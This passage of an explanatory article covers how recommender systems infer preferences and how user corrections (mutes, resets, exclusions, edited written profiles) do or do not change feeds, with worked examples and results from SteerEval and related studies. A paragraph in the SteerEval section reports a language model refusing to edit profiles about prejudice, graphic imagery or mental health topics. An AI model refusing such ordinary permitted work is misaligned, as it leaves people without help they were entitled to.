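# Letting users correct the preferences that AI systems infer about them

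## What a preference model is and how a person can correct it

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person, such as videos, songs or news stories, from a catalogue too large to browse. To pick well, it needs a preference model, which is whatever a system stores or computes about what a particular person wants. The model can be a list of numbers, a list of topics or a written text. AI assistants build preference models too, partly in the memory they keep between conversations.

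AI systems build preference models mostly from people's behaviour, but a log of clicks does not record people's reasons. Preference models therefore contain errors, and some systems let the person fix them. A correction is a deliberate attempt to change the preference model, which distinguishes it from ordinary use, even though the system continually learns from that too. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* that a lack of this control matters because people lose trust in a recommender they feel is manipulating them, and because a system that resists feedback can keep giving them a narrow set of suggestions based on their past behaviour.

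### Signals, numbers and words

A hypothetical viewer, Ruth, dislikes horror films. One evening she watches a dozen horror trailers to the end because her nephew has asked her to choose a film for a Halloween party. The next morning, her video feed is full of horror videos.

Ruth's viewing supplied implicit signals, which are behaviour that the system reads as evidence of preference. Explicit signals are deliberate statements, such as pressing "Like" or "Not interested". Platforms combine the two. TikTok's one-page user guide, *Control your scroll*, lists likes, comments, shares and follows alongside how long someone watched a video, whether they finished it, what they searched for and what other people with shared interests enjoyed. Ruth's feed therefore depends partly on what strangers watch. If people who finished the same trailers went on to watch ghost stories, the system will probably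 predict that she would like ghost stories too. Explicit signals are easier to interpret but can still be ambiguous. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, gives the example of someone who "likes" a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The person may like the awards, the artist or the dress.

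Systems often turn these signals into a form that people cannot read. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes a stored profile that contains recent listens, top tracks and artists, and a "user embedding". An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, which a machine-learning model adjusts until people with similar behaviour have similar lists. Each item gets a list of the same length, and a common way to match a person with an item is to multiply the two lists position by position and add up the products.

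If Ruth's list had only three positions, it might be (0.9, −0.3, 0.5) after the trailers. A new horror trailer at (0.8, −0.1, 0.4) scores 0.72 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.95. A baking video at (−0.2, 0.7, 0.6) scores −0.18 − 0.21 + 0.30 = −0.09, so the trailer ranks much higher. No position in Ruth's list stands for horror. The 0.9 may combine dark lighting, short running times and the habits of late-night viewers. Even if the platform displayed the list, she could not tell which number was wrong or what to replace it with.

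Ruth can correct a list of topics such as "horror, baking, hill walking" by striking out the first entry. A written profile is a preference model, or part of one, in ordinary language that the person can read and edit. It can record finer distinctions than a topic list, such as "enjoys a slow ghost story, can't stand gore". *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Meta system behind Instagram's editable Your Algorithm list, calls a set of interests legible when people can tell from its entries whether the system's inferences match their interests. The paper does not claim that this readable layer shows everything the recommender has learned, and the recommender still uses unreadable numbers alongside it. The paper also distinguishes legible from steerable, which means that a correction changes the output in the intended direction, so Ruth could have a list of interests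 that she can read but that has no effect on her feed.

### From the catalogue to the feed

A large platform doesn't have the computing power to run its best model on every video each time someone opens the app. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) describes a funnel that handles fewer candidates at each step, because the operations require more and more computation. Retrieval first picks a small pool of candidates from the whole catalogue. Ranking then scores and orders them.

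Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes how Explore, the app's discovery page, selects and ranks posts. The system first retrieves up to 1,500 photos and videos, including some from authors the user has engaged with and some that resemble posts the user has engaged with. A neural network then compares features of the user with features of each post and keeps the top 100, and a more complex network orders those by the reactions it predicts.

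In Ruth's case, retrieval might now fill a third of the pool with horror. A hill-walking documentary she would have loved may be missing from the pool, and ranking can only order the items that are in it.

The predicted reactions on Explore include liking a post, saving it, watching more than 95% of a video and pressing "Not interested". Cunningham and colleagues report that the core of a ranking formula is typically a weighted sum of such predictions, often with hundreds of further terms. A much reduced version, where P stands for a predicted probability, would be:

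score = 1 × P(watches to the end) + 2 × P(likes) − 5 × P(presses "Not interested")

These weights are invented. Suppose the system's three predictions for Ruth are 0.60, 0.05 and 0.02 for a horror trailer, and 0.40, 0.08 and 0.01 for a baking video. The trailer scores 0.60 and the baking video 0.51, so the trailer ranks first, although the system expects Ruth to like it less. If she then rejects several horror posts and the third prediction for the trailer rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the trailer's score falls to 0.40 and the baking video ranks first.

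### What each kind of correction changes

Pressing "Not interested" on a single item is the smallest correction. Instagram's system then tries to filter out similar content, but it has to infer whether Ruth objects to horror, to trailers or to one studio. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* describes a follow-up where viewers can say they have already watched the video or don't like it, and a separate command that stops recommendations from a whole channel. Either way, the correction adds a new signal without removing the old ones, so the dozen trailers Ruth finished still count as evidence that she likes horror. Guo and colleagues add that reactions to single items don't reveal what lasting preference the system inferred or whether a correction persisted.

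Deleting history removes some of the evidence used to infer a person's preferences. Ruth could remove the trailers from her watch history, which, according to YouTube, may reduce the chance of similar recommendations. She could also have turned the history off beforehand, as YouTube suggests for someone researching a school project on a subject that doesn't interest them. However, homepage recommendations disappear when a person has no significant history and has opted out of recommendations based on it, according to YouTube's *View, delete or turn watch history on or off*. Spotify offers a more selective option, letting a listener exclude a playlist from their taste profile. Because Spotify applies the exclusion inside the systems that build the profile, it can affect Home, Search, Discover Weekly and Radio together. The Recently Played shelf still draws on the unfiltered record.

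Editing a list of interests changes what the system has inferred about a user, but not the data behind the inference. TikTok's Manage Topics feature has sliders for more than ten popular topics, which Social Media Today called a "ham-fisted" way to customise a feed. Such a list helps Ruth only if one of its topics closely matches what she wants to change. If she turned down a slider for entertainment in general, she would lose the comedies as well.

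Rewriting a profile removes that limit, because the person can add a statement that no designer foresaw. Commercial services have only begun to open their profiles in this way. Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* announced a test that lets paying listeners in New Zealand see and shape the service's model of their taste, which affects the app's homepage. The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026) observed that, for the previous decade, Spotify had never shown listeners what its recommendation engine had concluded.

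*A Survey of Controllable Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts edits to profiles and edits to history in one class. In its notation, the recommender is a learned function *f* that takes a person's profile and history as input. Either kind of edit changes the input but leaves *f* the same, including anything it has learned about people who finish horror trailers.

Ruth might also ask in words for "no more horror, and something about hill walking". Instagram's Tune Your Algorithm feature lets people say what they want to see more or less of. *SteerEval (2026)*, a framework for testing recommenders that work from written profiles, notes that large language models should ideally let such systems respond to more nuanced instructions than older controls allowed. The system still has to interpret the request, and it may apply it only to this evening or store it as a standing preference.

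The most drastic correction is to reset everything. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) announced a test of such a reset for Explore, Reels and Feed. A reset would clear Ruth's baking and hill walking recommendations along with the horror, but Fortune (2024) reported that Instagram's version does not delete the user's data. A guide from the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, quotes a similar account of TikTok's "refresh", in which the app shows new topics for a while but can later return to the old ones because the company's servers still hold the old data.

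Persistence is whether a correction still holds after the person keeps using the system and the system keeps learning. Relapse is the return of rejected content after the person stops signalling disinterest or engages with that content again. For example, if Ruth corrects her feed in November and watches one more trailer with her nephew in December, a relapse may follow.

### From scrutable user models to written profiles

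The idea that people should be able to inspect and correct such models is about three decades old. *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling* (Kay, 1994) described software for building user models, a broader class that covers a person's knowledge and beliefs as well as their preferences. The toolkit included viewers that helped people make sure their models were correct. The paper also described two systems that used the toolkit. One coached people in using a text editor, and the other was a movie advisor that built a model of the user and filtered a database of films with it.

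Kay (2001), in *Learner Control*, called a model "scrutable" if its owner can see both the model and the processes that led to its conclusions. Ruth would see the entry "likes horror" and also the twelve trailers that produced it. Kay argued that people should be able to see and control their personal information, and that they can judge whether a model is right, which helps when a system infers too much from too little. Programmers would also be more accountable if they knew that users would look. One practical obstacle is that users may not understand the entries. A pupil who finds "minuend" in a model of their mathematics cannot correct it without knowing the word. In a shorter article on a personalised newspaper, *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) gave the feeling of control as the strongest reason for scrutability, because readers who know that a page has adapted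 to them naturally wonder what other people see and what they themselves are missing.

By 2022 language models had made it plausible to use a short text as a preference model. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed that a recommender should summarize a person's ratings and viewing history in a text of limited length, then choose items from that text alone. In their illustration, a draft profile infers from someone's film ratings that the person likes films about prison and dislikes romantic comedies. The person deletes the statement about prison films and explains that they dislike drunken antics but welcome more refined romantic comedies. The system then stops recommending *The Green Mile* and starts recommending *Roman Holiday*.

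The most obvious reason given for describing a user's preferences in text is transparency. If the system uses only the text, people can read everything it uses. They can also easily remove errors, including the common one in which a passing interest fills a feed for weeks. When their interests change sharply, for example because a relationship or their circumstances have changed, editing a sentence may achieve what would otherwise take many new ratings. People can also state aspirations that viewing data can't show, such as wanting to stop watching horror every night.

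This last reason also exposes a weakness in the proposal, which Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge. What people say they prefer can differ from what they choose, so an accurate description of someone's behaviour may seem wrong to that person, and a description the person endorses may predict their choices badly. Radlinski and colleagues suggested storing preferences that the user has stated or confirmed separately from those the system has inferred. They also worried about effort, because a longer summary holds more information but takes more work to check. Users of early filtering systems who edited their keyword profiles had failed to improve their results, though Radlinski and colleagues suspected that the keywords were the cause. In a small trial, they gave LaMDA, a Google language model, one-line descriptions such as "space exploration movies that are funny" and got back mostly apt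 suggestions. The trial involved no users, and one-line descriptions cover much less than a person's whole taste.

Whether corrections are worth offering therefore depends on evidence about three questions. The first is whether a correction changes what the system shows, since an edit affects the feed only if it gets through retrieval and ranking. The second is whether the change lasts as the system keeps learning from everything the person watches afterwards. The third is whether people make corrections at all, since Cunningham and colleagues report that controls over ranking often have low usage rates.

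## How a correction reaches, or fails to reach, what the system shows

Suppose Ruth tells her video app in plain words that she wants no more horror. The app already ranks videos by a weighted sum of the reactions it predicts, so a simple way to act on her request is to add one more term to the sum. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, propose a method of this kind. They write the ordinary score of item *i* for user *u* as

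score(u, i) = w₁ × f₁(u, i) + w₂ × f₂(u, i) + …

where each *f* is a predicted reaction and each *w* is its weight. When the person makes a request *r*, the score becomes

score(u, i, r) = score(u, i) + c × v(u, i, r)

Here *v* estimates how well the item satisfies the request, and *c* sets how much the request counts against everything else.

### When a penalty is too small

For simplicity, let *v* be −1 for a video that Ruth has ruled out and 0 for any other, so that *c* is the size of the penalty. A horror trailer scores 0.80 before the penalty, and a hill-walking documentary scores 0.60. A penalty of 0.15 lowers the trailer to 0.65, and it still ranks first. A penalty of 0.25 lowers it to 0.55, below the documentary. Any penalty below 0.20 leaves the order unchanged. Ruth sees only the order, so she cannot tell a weak correction from one that the app discarded.

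The gap varies from video to video. Horror that closely resembles what Ruth watched to the end tends to have the highest predicted scores, so a fixed penalty removes it last. The app also has to recognise horror. If it rates a comic ghost story as only half horror, *v* is −0.5, and a penalty of 0.25 lowers the score by only 0.125. Even a successful penalty may only move the trailer from first to second, which makes little difference in a feed that shows both.

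The gap between two scores can be an artifact of how the system calculates them. Carroll and colleagues got better results when they ranked all the films on each of the score's two parts separately and combined the ranks than when they added the two parts directly. They suspect this was because the two sets of scores had very different distributions.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could let each user set the weight on their own requests. Platforms typically choose their weights through A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of the system, so a weight set by the platform will probably depend on what the tests measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that inform a launch typically run for one or two weeks and track clicks, impressions and quality. That can be too short to show a change's long-term effect. When YouTube lowered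 the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a comparison group.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code for its For You feed, which handles two kinds of correction differently. According to X (2026), a model predicts the probability of fifteen reactions to each post, including pressing "Not interested", blocking the author and reporting the post, and the post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities. Before scoring, X removes posts that contain a muted keyword or come from a blocked account. No predicted reaction can therefore outweigh a mute, but a mute affects only posts that contain the word. If Ruth muted "horror", the feed could still show her a horror film trailer that never used the word, but it would remove a friend's post about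 a horror of a train journey.

X added its working weights to the public code in August 2026, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads each release, gives the weight on "Not interested" as −55.72 in the latest release, compared with −43.2 in August, and the weight on a like as 0.708. These weights multiply predictions, so pressing the button lowers another post's score only if it changes the predictions for that post. If the press raises the predicted chance that Ruth will reject another trailer from 1% to 2%, that trailer loses about 0.56 points, more than three-quarters of what a like predicted with certainty would add. If the model applies the press only to one account, its predictions for other trailers may not change, and those trailers would lose nothing.

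Twitter's earlier published formula also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* concluded that people could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving negative feedback, but said that more explicit controls would be far better.

### The limit set by retrieval

All of these terms apply only to candidates that retrieval has already picked. Suppose Ruth asks for hill walking, but none of the 1,500 candidates in her pool is about it. Then *v* is 0 for every candidate, so their order stays the same whether *c* is 0.2 or 2,000.

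Requests for less of something are easier to meet than requests for more. If a third of the pool is horror, filtering it out still leaves 1,000 other candidates, so the system doesn't have to search the catalogue again. A platform that acts on requests only at the ranking stage can therefore seem to respond when people remove topics but not when they add them.

In X's system, a request for different posts would have to affect the step that finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. This step compares an embedding of each post with an embedding of the user, which is built from the user's features and engagement history. Muting a word can remove posts from the resulting pool, but it doesn't add other posts to replace them.

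Retrieval often involves billions of items, too many for a large language model to judge each one against the request. Carroll and colleagues instead have a language model make a sample of these judgements in advance, then train two embedding models to imitate them. One model embeds the user and the request, the other embeds each item, and the product of the two embeddings estimates *v*. The platform can compute the item embeddings beforehand, so a new request needs only one new embedding. Guo and colleagues describe a different method at Meta, which uses the name of an interest that someone adds as a search query, even if nothing in the person's history supports that interest.

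### Which recommendations a person can obtain

The retrieval limit is one example of a wider problem. Recommenders let users act on them in only certain ways, and some items may stay out of reach whatever a user does. *Recommendations and User Agency* (Dean, Rich and Recht, 2019) calls an item reachable for a user if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. A user's recourse is the percentage of unseen items they can reach, and an item is available if at least one user can reach it.

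The analysis covers recommenders that predict ratings by multiplying a user's embedding (a list of numbers) by an item's embedding. When someone changes a rating, the system recalculates that person's embedding and leaves the items' embeddings unchanged.

For a system that recommends only its top item, the main result is that an item is unavailable if its list is a weighted average of other items' lists. Geometrically, the available items are the corners of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the items. For example, a horror trailer might have the list (1, 0), a baking video (0, 1) and a comedy about a haunted bakery (0.5, 0.5). If Ruth's list is (a, b), the videos score a, b and (a + b)/2. An average never exceeds the larger of its two numbers, so the comedy would never rank first, even if it were Ruth's favourite and she changed every rating she had given. Showing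 more items at a time eases the problem. With two places to fill, the comedy would come second whenever a and b differed.

More complex models need more extensive controls to give people the same recourse. Suppose every item is available and each list has *d* numbers. A user who can freely change the ratings of *d* items can then reach every item, as long as those *d* items' lists are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With fewer ratings, the user can move through only part of the space. If Ruth can change just one rating, for example, her pair (a, b) moves along a line, and the pairs that would bring up what she wants may lie off that line. In a model with 256 numbers per person, the guarantee requires 256 suitable ratings. It also assumes that a rating can be any number, whereas real scales stop at five stars or so.

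Dean and colleagues tried this on a MovieLens dataset of about ten million ratings of 10,681 films. With 16 numbers per list, they found that about 60% of films were available to users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 numbers, about 99% were. These figures are lower bounds because the test can miss films that someone could reach. The unavailable films tended to have fewer and lower ratings, and a film the system never recommends is unlikely to get more ratings.

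These figures seem to favour large models, but recourse also depends on which actions the system allows. Users with long histories had more recourse when they could edit their past ratings, because they had more ratings to change. When users could only react to five new films and the old ratings stood, the smaller models gave more recourse, and users with long histories tended to have less. Ruth is in much the same position when she presses "Not interested" on whatever the app shows her. Five films picked at random also gave slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings, so a feed full of items a person is predicted to like may leave them less able to change it.

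Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, consider systems that choose partly at random, and measure how high a person could raise the probability of a given recommendation. They argue that reachability does not inherently conflict with accuracy. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) accounts for time by defining measures of how far a user could shift a recommendation through their ratings over several future rounds, and how far different ratings in past rounds would have shifted it.

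A change can be reachable in principle but take more work than most people will do. Hardly anyone will re-rate 256 films to get rid of horror. Dean and colleagues warn that if the assumed difficulty of each action doesn't match how people behave, the analysis "may lend an appearance of fairness without substance". Their analysis also covers only a single round of recommendations, so an item that Ruth reaches today could drop out of her recommendations once she watches something else.

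### A correction as evidence or as a standing instruction

Whether a correction lasts depends partly on how the system stores it. The system can treat the correction as evidence to weigh with its other observations, or as an instruction that holds until the user changes it.

If a system treats a correction as evidence, Bayes' rule determines how much the correction changes its estimate. Suppose the system puts the probability that Ruth likes horror at 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and she says she doesn't like it. If people who dislike horror are 20 times as likely to say this as people who like it, her denial has a likelihood ratio of 1/20. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 9/20, or 0.45, so the probability falls to 0.45/1.45 = 0.31.

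Over the following weeks Ruth watches five more horror videos. Each has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that a person who likes horror is twice as likely to watch it as a person who doesn't. The odds double five times:

| | Odds | Belief that Ruth likes horror |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 9 | 0.90 |
| After the denial | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| After one viewing | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| After two viewings | 1.8 | 0.64 |
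| After three viewings | 3.6 | 0.78 |
| After four viewings | 7.2 | 0.88 |
| After five viewings | 14.4 | 0.94 |

The system is now more confident than it was before she corrected it. Each step follows correctly from the ratios, but the calculation does not record that she might have expected her denial to last. Few recommenders keep a single explicit figure like this, but any system that continues to weigh new behaviour against old statements can return to an inference the user has corrected, much as old topics can return after TikTok's "refresh".

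The calculation also assumes that the five viewings are independent. If Ruth watched all five on one evening because her nephew was visiting, they have a single cause and should count roughly once, so one doubling would leave the belief at 0.47. A system that cannot distinguish what she watched because of a visitor from what she watched out of her own taste will give such viewings too much weight, and a burst of unusual behaviour can then outweigh a considered statement.

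A stored exclusion would have kept horror from appearing even if the belief climbed to 0.94, because the system would check the exclusion separately before showing anything. In Meta's system, Guo and colleagues likewise keep the interests that users add or suppress outside the process that updates inferred interests, so that later inference does not silently undo a correction. An inferred interest can expire when the behaviour behind it fades, but an explicit choice stays until the user changes it.

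An exclusion of this kind need not change what the model has learned. It is a form of what Shen and colleagues call post-processing, which alters only a system's output. If Ruth lifts the exclusion a year later, she may see as much horror as before. The exclusion also works only as well as the system defines horror, and it stays in force even if she set it by mistake. If the system instead treats her correction as evidence, ordinary use gradually corrects an accidental tap. The same choice between information and command arises in the off-switch game, a theoretical model of whether a machine that is unsure what a person wants will let that person turn it off.

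### Stated wishes against behaviour

Much of the dispute over whether to give priority to what people say or what they do is about the ratio of 2 in Ruth's example. Using that ratio assumes that people watch what they want to watch. If people who want to be rid of horror watch it as often, when it appears, as people who want it, the ratio is 1. Each viewing then provides no information about what Ruth wants, and the belief stays at 0.31 however many trailers she finishes.

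*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives reasons to doubt the assumption. In its example, a party guest empties a bowl of crisps almost without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The paper models a person as two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking, and treats the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones. If an item on a platform tempts the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise, the forward-looking self decides whether to stay.

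Let *p* be the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self. Under these rules, once the forward-looking self has had enough, the person watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, which is one item when *p* is 0.5 and nine when *p* is 0.9. A platform that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 would therefore record an average of eight more items per session, all of them worthless to the person by this standard. The platform in the model makes no money from the extra time. It aims only to make its users happy but treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix the problem.

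There is some evidence from platforms that people don't always approve of what they engage with. Cunningham and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Participants in their workshop also thought that deliberate acts, such as bookmarking an item or following its producer, tend to be more valuable for long-term retention than passive ones. Behaviour therefore ranges from near-reflex to something close to a stated wish, and a system could give more weight to more deliberate acts.

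Stated wishes should not always override what a system infers from behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that it is as wrong to assume that every appeal to impulse harms people as it is to ignore the harm that some do. What people consume sometimes does reflect what they want, and most people wouldn't want every temptation removed. Carroll and colleagues point out that people will put only a small part of their preferences into words, so the system must infer the rest from behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues note that some people use controls much more than others, which biases the data, and that people can game both controls and engagement.

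People also misstate what they want. Ruth might ask for hill-walking documentaries because she thinks she ought to watch them, then skip every one. She might say "horror" when she means gore, and lose the slow ghost stories she enjoys. Even an accurate request can go out of date. By next winter her nephew may have won her over to the films she excluded last November, and the exclusion would still hide them. In each of these cases her behaviour is the better guide, and a system that ignored it would serve her worse.

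An exclusion that outlives her dislike is easier to put right, though, than one that her behaviour wrongly overrides. She can delete the outdated exclusion, provided that the app shows it to her and she remembers to look. If behaviour overrides an exclusion she still wants, she has to notice that horror has returned and correct the app again, and five more trailers may undo that correction. This favours keeping exclusions until the person removes them. Behaviour is a better reason to override requests for more of something, since a person who skips thirty hill-walking videos has given fairly good evidence of not wanting those videos. The app could show fewer hill-walking videos but keep the request on file, in case the person disliked those particular videos rather than the subject.

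## Tests with simulated edits to written profiles

Researchers can test whether a recommender responds to edits in a written profile without recruiting people to write them. They take a real person's ratings from a public dataset, have a language model summarise them as a profile, and have a recommender use the profile to rank a set of items. Then they change the text, by a fixed rule or with a language model, and rank the same items again. If the edit asks for less horror, horror films should rank lower the second time. Only the text changes between the two rankings, so any difference comes from the edit, apart from some random variation.

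### What SteerEval measured

*SteerEval*, which researchers at Cornell University and Ithaca College released in January 2026, applies this design to films. The researchers generated each profile from the first 50 films that a MovieLens user had rated. They then tried to steer the recommendations towards or away from 94 topics: 19 genres and 75 content warnings from Does the Dog Die, a website where visitors vote on whether a film contains upsetting events. For each topic, they added a sentence such as "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" to the profiles of 10 users, which gave 940 tests in each direction.

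Each ranking contained 100 films of similar popularity, 50 relevant to the topic and 50 not. One recommender was a language model that read the profile and each film's title and description, then predicted a rating. The other converted the profile and each film's text into embeddings and ranked the films by their similarity to the profile.

The measure of success was the change in AUC (area under the curve). If each relevant film is paired with each irrelevant one, the AUC is the share of the 2,500 pairs (50 × 50) in which the relevant film ranks higher. It is 1 if all the relevant films come first, 0 if they all come last, and about 0.5 if the order is random. After a request for more, the language model's AUC rose by 0.0476 on average, a net gain of 119 pairs. Each pair gained moves a relevant film up past an irrelevant one, so the average relevant film rose about 2.4 places (119/50) in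 the list of 100. After a request for less, the AUC fell by 0.0266, or about 67 pairs, and the average relevant film dropped about 1.3 places.

| Recommender and topics | Change in AUC after a request for more | Change in AUC after a request for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, all 94 topics | +0.0476 (119 pairs) | −0.0266 (67 pairs) |
| Language model, 19 genres | +0.1095 (274 pairs) | −0.0654 (164 pairs) |
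| Language model, 75 content warnings | +0.0320 (80 pairs) | −0.0168 (42 pairs) |
| Embeddings, all 94 topics | +0.0636 (159 pairs) | +0.0473 (118 pairs) |

These averages are small. If the first ranking was random with respect to the topic, moving every unwanted film to the bottom would mean reordering about 1,250 pairs, and 67 is roughly 5% of that. Someone who says they don't want mystery films would still see many of them. Requests for more of a genre had a more visible effect, adding about two films of that genre to the top ten.

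The language model usually moved topics in the right direction. Of the 94 topics, 89 rose after an edit requesting more of the topic, and 76 fell after an edit requesting less. The paper reports that both average effects are highly statistically significant, but its test treats all 940 cases as independent even though they involve the same 10 users. The results are therefore better evidence that the effects hold across topics than that they hold across people.

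The effects also depended on how the researchers made the edit. When a language model rewrote the whole profile to fit the request, the effects grew to +0.0589 and −0.0379, perhaps because the rewrite removed statements that conflicted with the request. Rewriting a whole profile is also the most work for a person. When a language model phrased the added sentence, the effects shrank to +0.0417 and −0.0198. The researchers had tuned their standard sentences to work well, so people's own phrasing may have smaller effects.

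Most of these edits added a preference rather than correcting a mistake. The language model that wrote the profiles had instructions not to mention genres, so a typical profile described tone, pacing and themes. The results therefore show little about what would happen if Ruth found "loves horror" in her profile and deleted it.

### Why asking for less can bring more

Adding a sentence that said the user did not want a topic made the embedding recommender rank films on that topic higher instead of lower, by about 2.4 places on average. If Ruth's app worked like this, writing "does not want horror" in her profile could bring her more horror than leaving the profile alone.

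This happens because the word "horror" moves the profile's embedding closer to those of horror films, and the words "does not want" don't move it far enough away again. In *TEARS*, Penaloza, Gouvert and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with a recommender that combines a written profile with a person's history. When the text was only a short request for less of a genre, mentioning the genre was enough to raise it in the recommendations.

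Embeddings have the same weakness outside recommendation. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The software missed all 56 changes of meaning in the test. One change turned an instruction to withhold a study drug into an instruction to administer it, yet the two sentences had a similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Models that match text with audio have a similar weakness. In one model tested in *The Sound of Absence* (2026), negating a sound changed the text's embedding only 12% as much as naming a different sound.

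Embeddings do contain some information about negation. Frias also compared reversed instructions with paraphrases that shared just as many words with the original. The best models usually distinguished the two, including one from mxbai, the model family that SteerEval used. In ordinary writing, however, a reversal may change a single word while a paraphrase changes most of them, so the difference in wording outweighs the difference in meaning.

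One remedy is to handle the unwanted topic separately. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, tested this on 3,452 document searches that each excluded something explicitly. With ordinary embeddings, the document about the excluded subject still reached the top five in 73% to 89% of searches, depending on the model. Their method has a language model pick out the excluded subject, then scores each document as

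score = similarity to the whole request − β × similarity to the excluded subject

A β that is too small leaves the unwanted item on top, as with the penalty on horror in Ruth's feed. A β of 0.3 cut the share of searches with an excluded document in the top five to between 39% and 54%, and the models found the right document almost as often as before. A β of 1 nearly eliminated the excluded documents, but the models found the right document only about 80% of the time, down from about 94%. Some of the right documents they missed mentioned the excluded subject in passing, such as a page about a suitable film that listed an excluded actor.

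Penaloza and colleagues likewise got requests for less of something to work by subtracting the text's embedding from the embedding of the person's history. Both remedies require the system to recognise that a statement is negative and identify what it rejects. That is easy if Ruth presses a button to suppress a topic, but harder if she writes that she enjoys a slow ghost story but can't stand gore, because the system has to subtract only the gore.

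A language model that reads the request and the item together can handle such sentences better. *NevIR* (2023) is a benchmark built from pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each document has a matching question, and a system must rank the right document first for both questions, which random ordering achieves 25% of the time. In *Reproducing NevIR* (2025), van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues tested newer systems. Most embedding models scored below 25%, and the best scored 39%. A small Llama 3.1 language model scored 29.7%, while OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, scored 77.3%. Language models have improved a great deal since then but are still too expensive to run on a whole catalogue, so a platform may use embeddings for retrieval and a language model for ranking. A request for no horror could then fill the candidate pool with horror, which the language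 model would have to rank low.

### What the language model did not know about the films

Even when the language model moved a topic in the right direction, it moved content warnings much less than genres. A request to avoid films in which the dog dies lowered the AUC by only 0.0011, or about three pairs out of 2,500. Such requests are one of the main reasons to have a written profile, since few recommenders offer a button for them.

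A short film description seldom reveals whether a dog dies, so the model may have lacked the information to identify which films to move. To test this, the researchers created an "oracle" version, in which each film's text included a note on whether the topic applied. With the notes, the change in AUC after requests for fewer films with a given content warning grew from −0.0168 to −0.1721, or from 42 pairs to 430. The average relevant film fell by 8.6 places, compared with less than one without the notes. For genres, about which the model already had more information, the effect of a request for less rose from 164 pairs to 376.

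The oracle result suggests that the language model was held back more by missing information about the films than by negation. The same small Llama 3.1 model, given the same sentence about what the user did not want, moved the films ten times as far once it was told which ones to move. Part of the gain may have come from the note drawing attention to the topic. A larger or newer model would probably have more information about the films to begin with, so SteerEval's figures may underestimate what current systems can do.

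Still, 430 pairs is only about a third of the number needed to rank every unwanted film last. A platform with reliable labels for a topic can do better by filtering out the labelled films. A written profile is most useful for wishes that no label covers, but the recommender is also most likely to lack information about those wishes.

Some requests failed earlier, when the language model refused to edit the profile or misread the topic. The researchers started with 128 content warnings and dropped 53 because this happened in more than a quarter of responses. Refusals were especially common for requests to see more films involving prejudice, graphic imagery or certain mental health topics, and the researchers suspect that the model's safety training was the cause. People may have good reasons to mention such subjects in a profile, including a wish to avoid them.

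### When training leaves out dislikes

A recommender can also fail to respond to a dislike because its training data contained hardly any dislikes. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict ratings of films and hotels from profiles based on people's reviews. They used another language model to add a new like to the profiles of 200 users. The share of matching items in the top ten rose for every feature they tried, by about 20 percentage points for comedy and 35 for horror. When they changed an existing like into a dislike, the share fell only slightly. The average rating in their data was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of the profiles contained only likes.

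Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, tested this explanation more directly. They trained one version of a film recommender on profiles that listed only likes, and another on profiles that also listed dislikes, taken from films the person had rated 2 stars or lower. They then changed statements such as "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror". Only the version trained with dislikes consistently recommended less of the genre.

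Deleting every reference to a genre, by contrast, reduced it even in the version trained only on likes. On such a system, Ruth would do better to delete "enjoys horror" than to replace it with "dislikes horror". Many services may have only likes to train on, because purchases and plays record what people chose, not what they disliked. Two of the study's three datasets, one of clothes and one of music, contained no dislikes.

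In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (2026) found a deeper problem with Ramos and colleagues' recommender. They closely matched its reported accuracy, then gave it three short profiles. The first described a fan of romantic comedies, the second added action and thrillers, and the third described a fan of crime and mystery. The recommender rated the same 330 films for each profile, 110 each from romance, action and crime.

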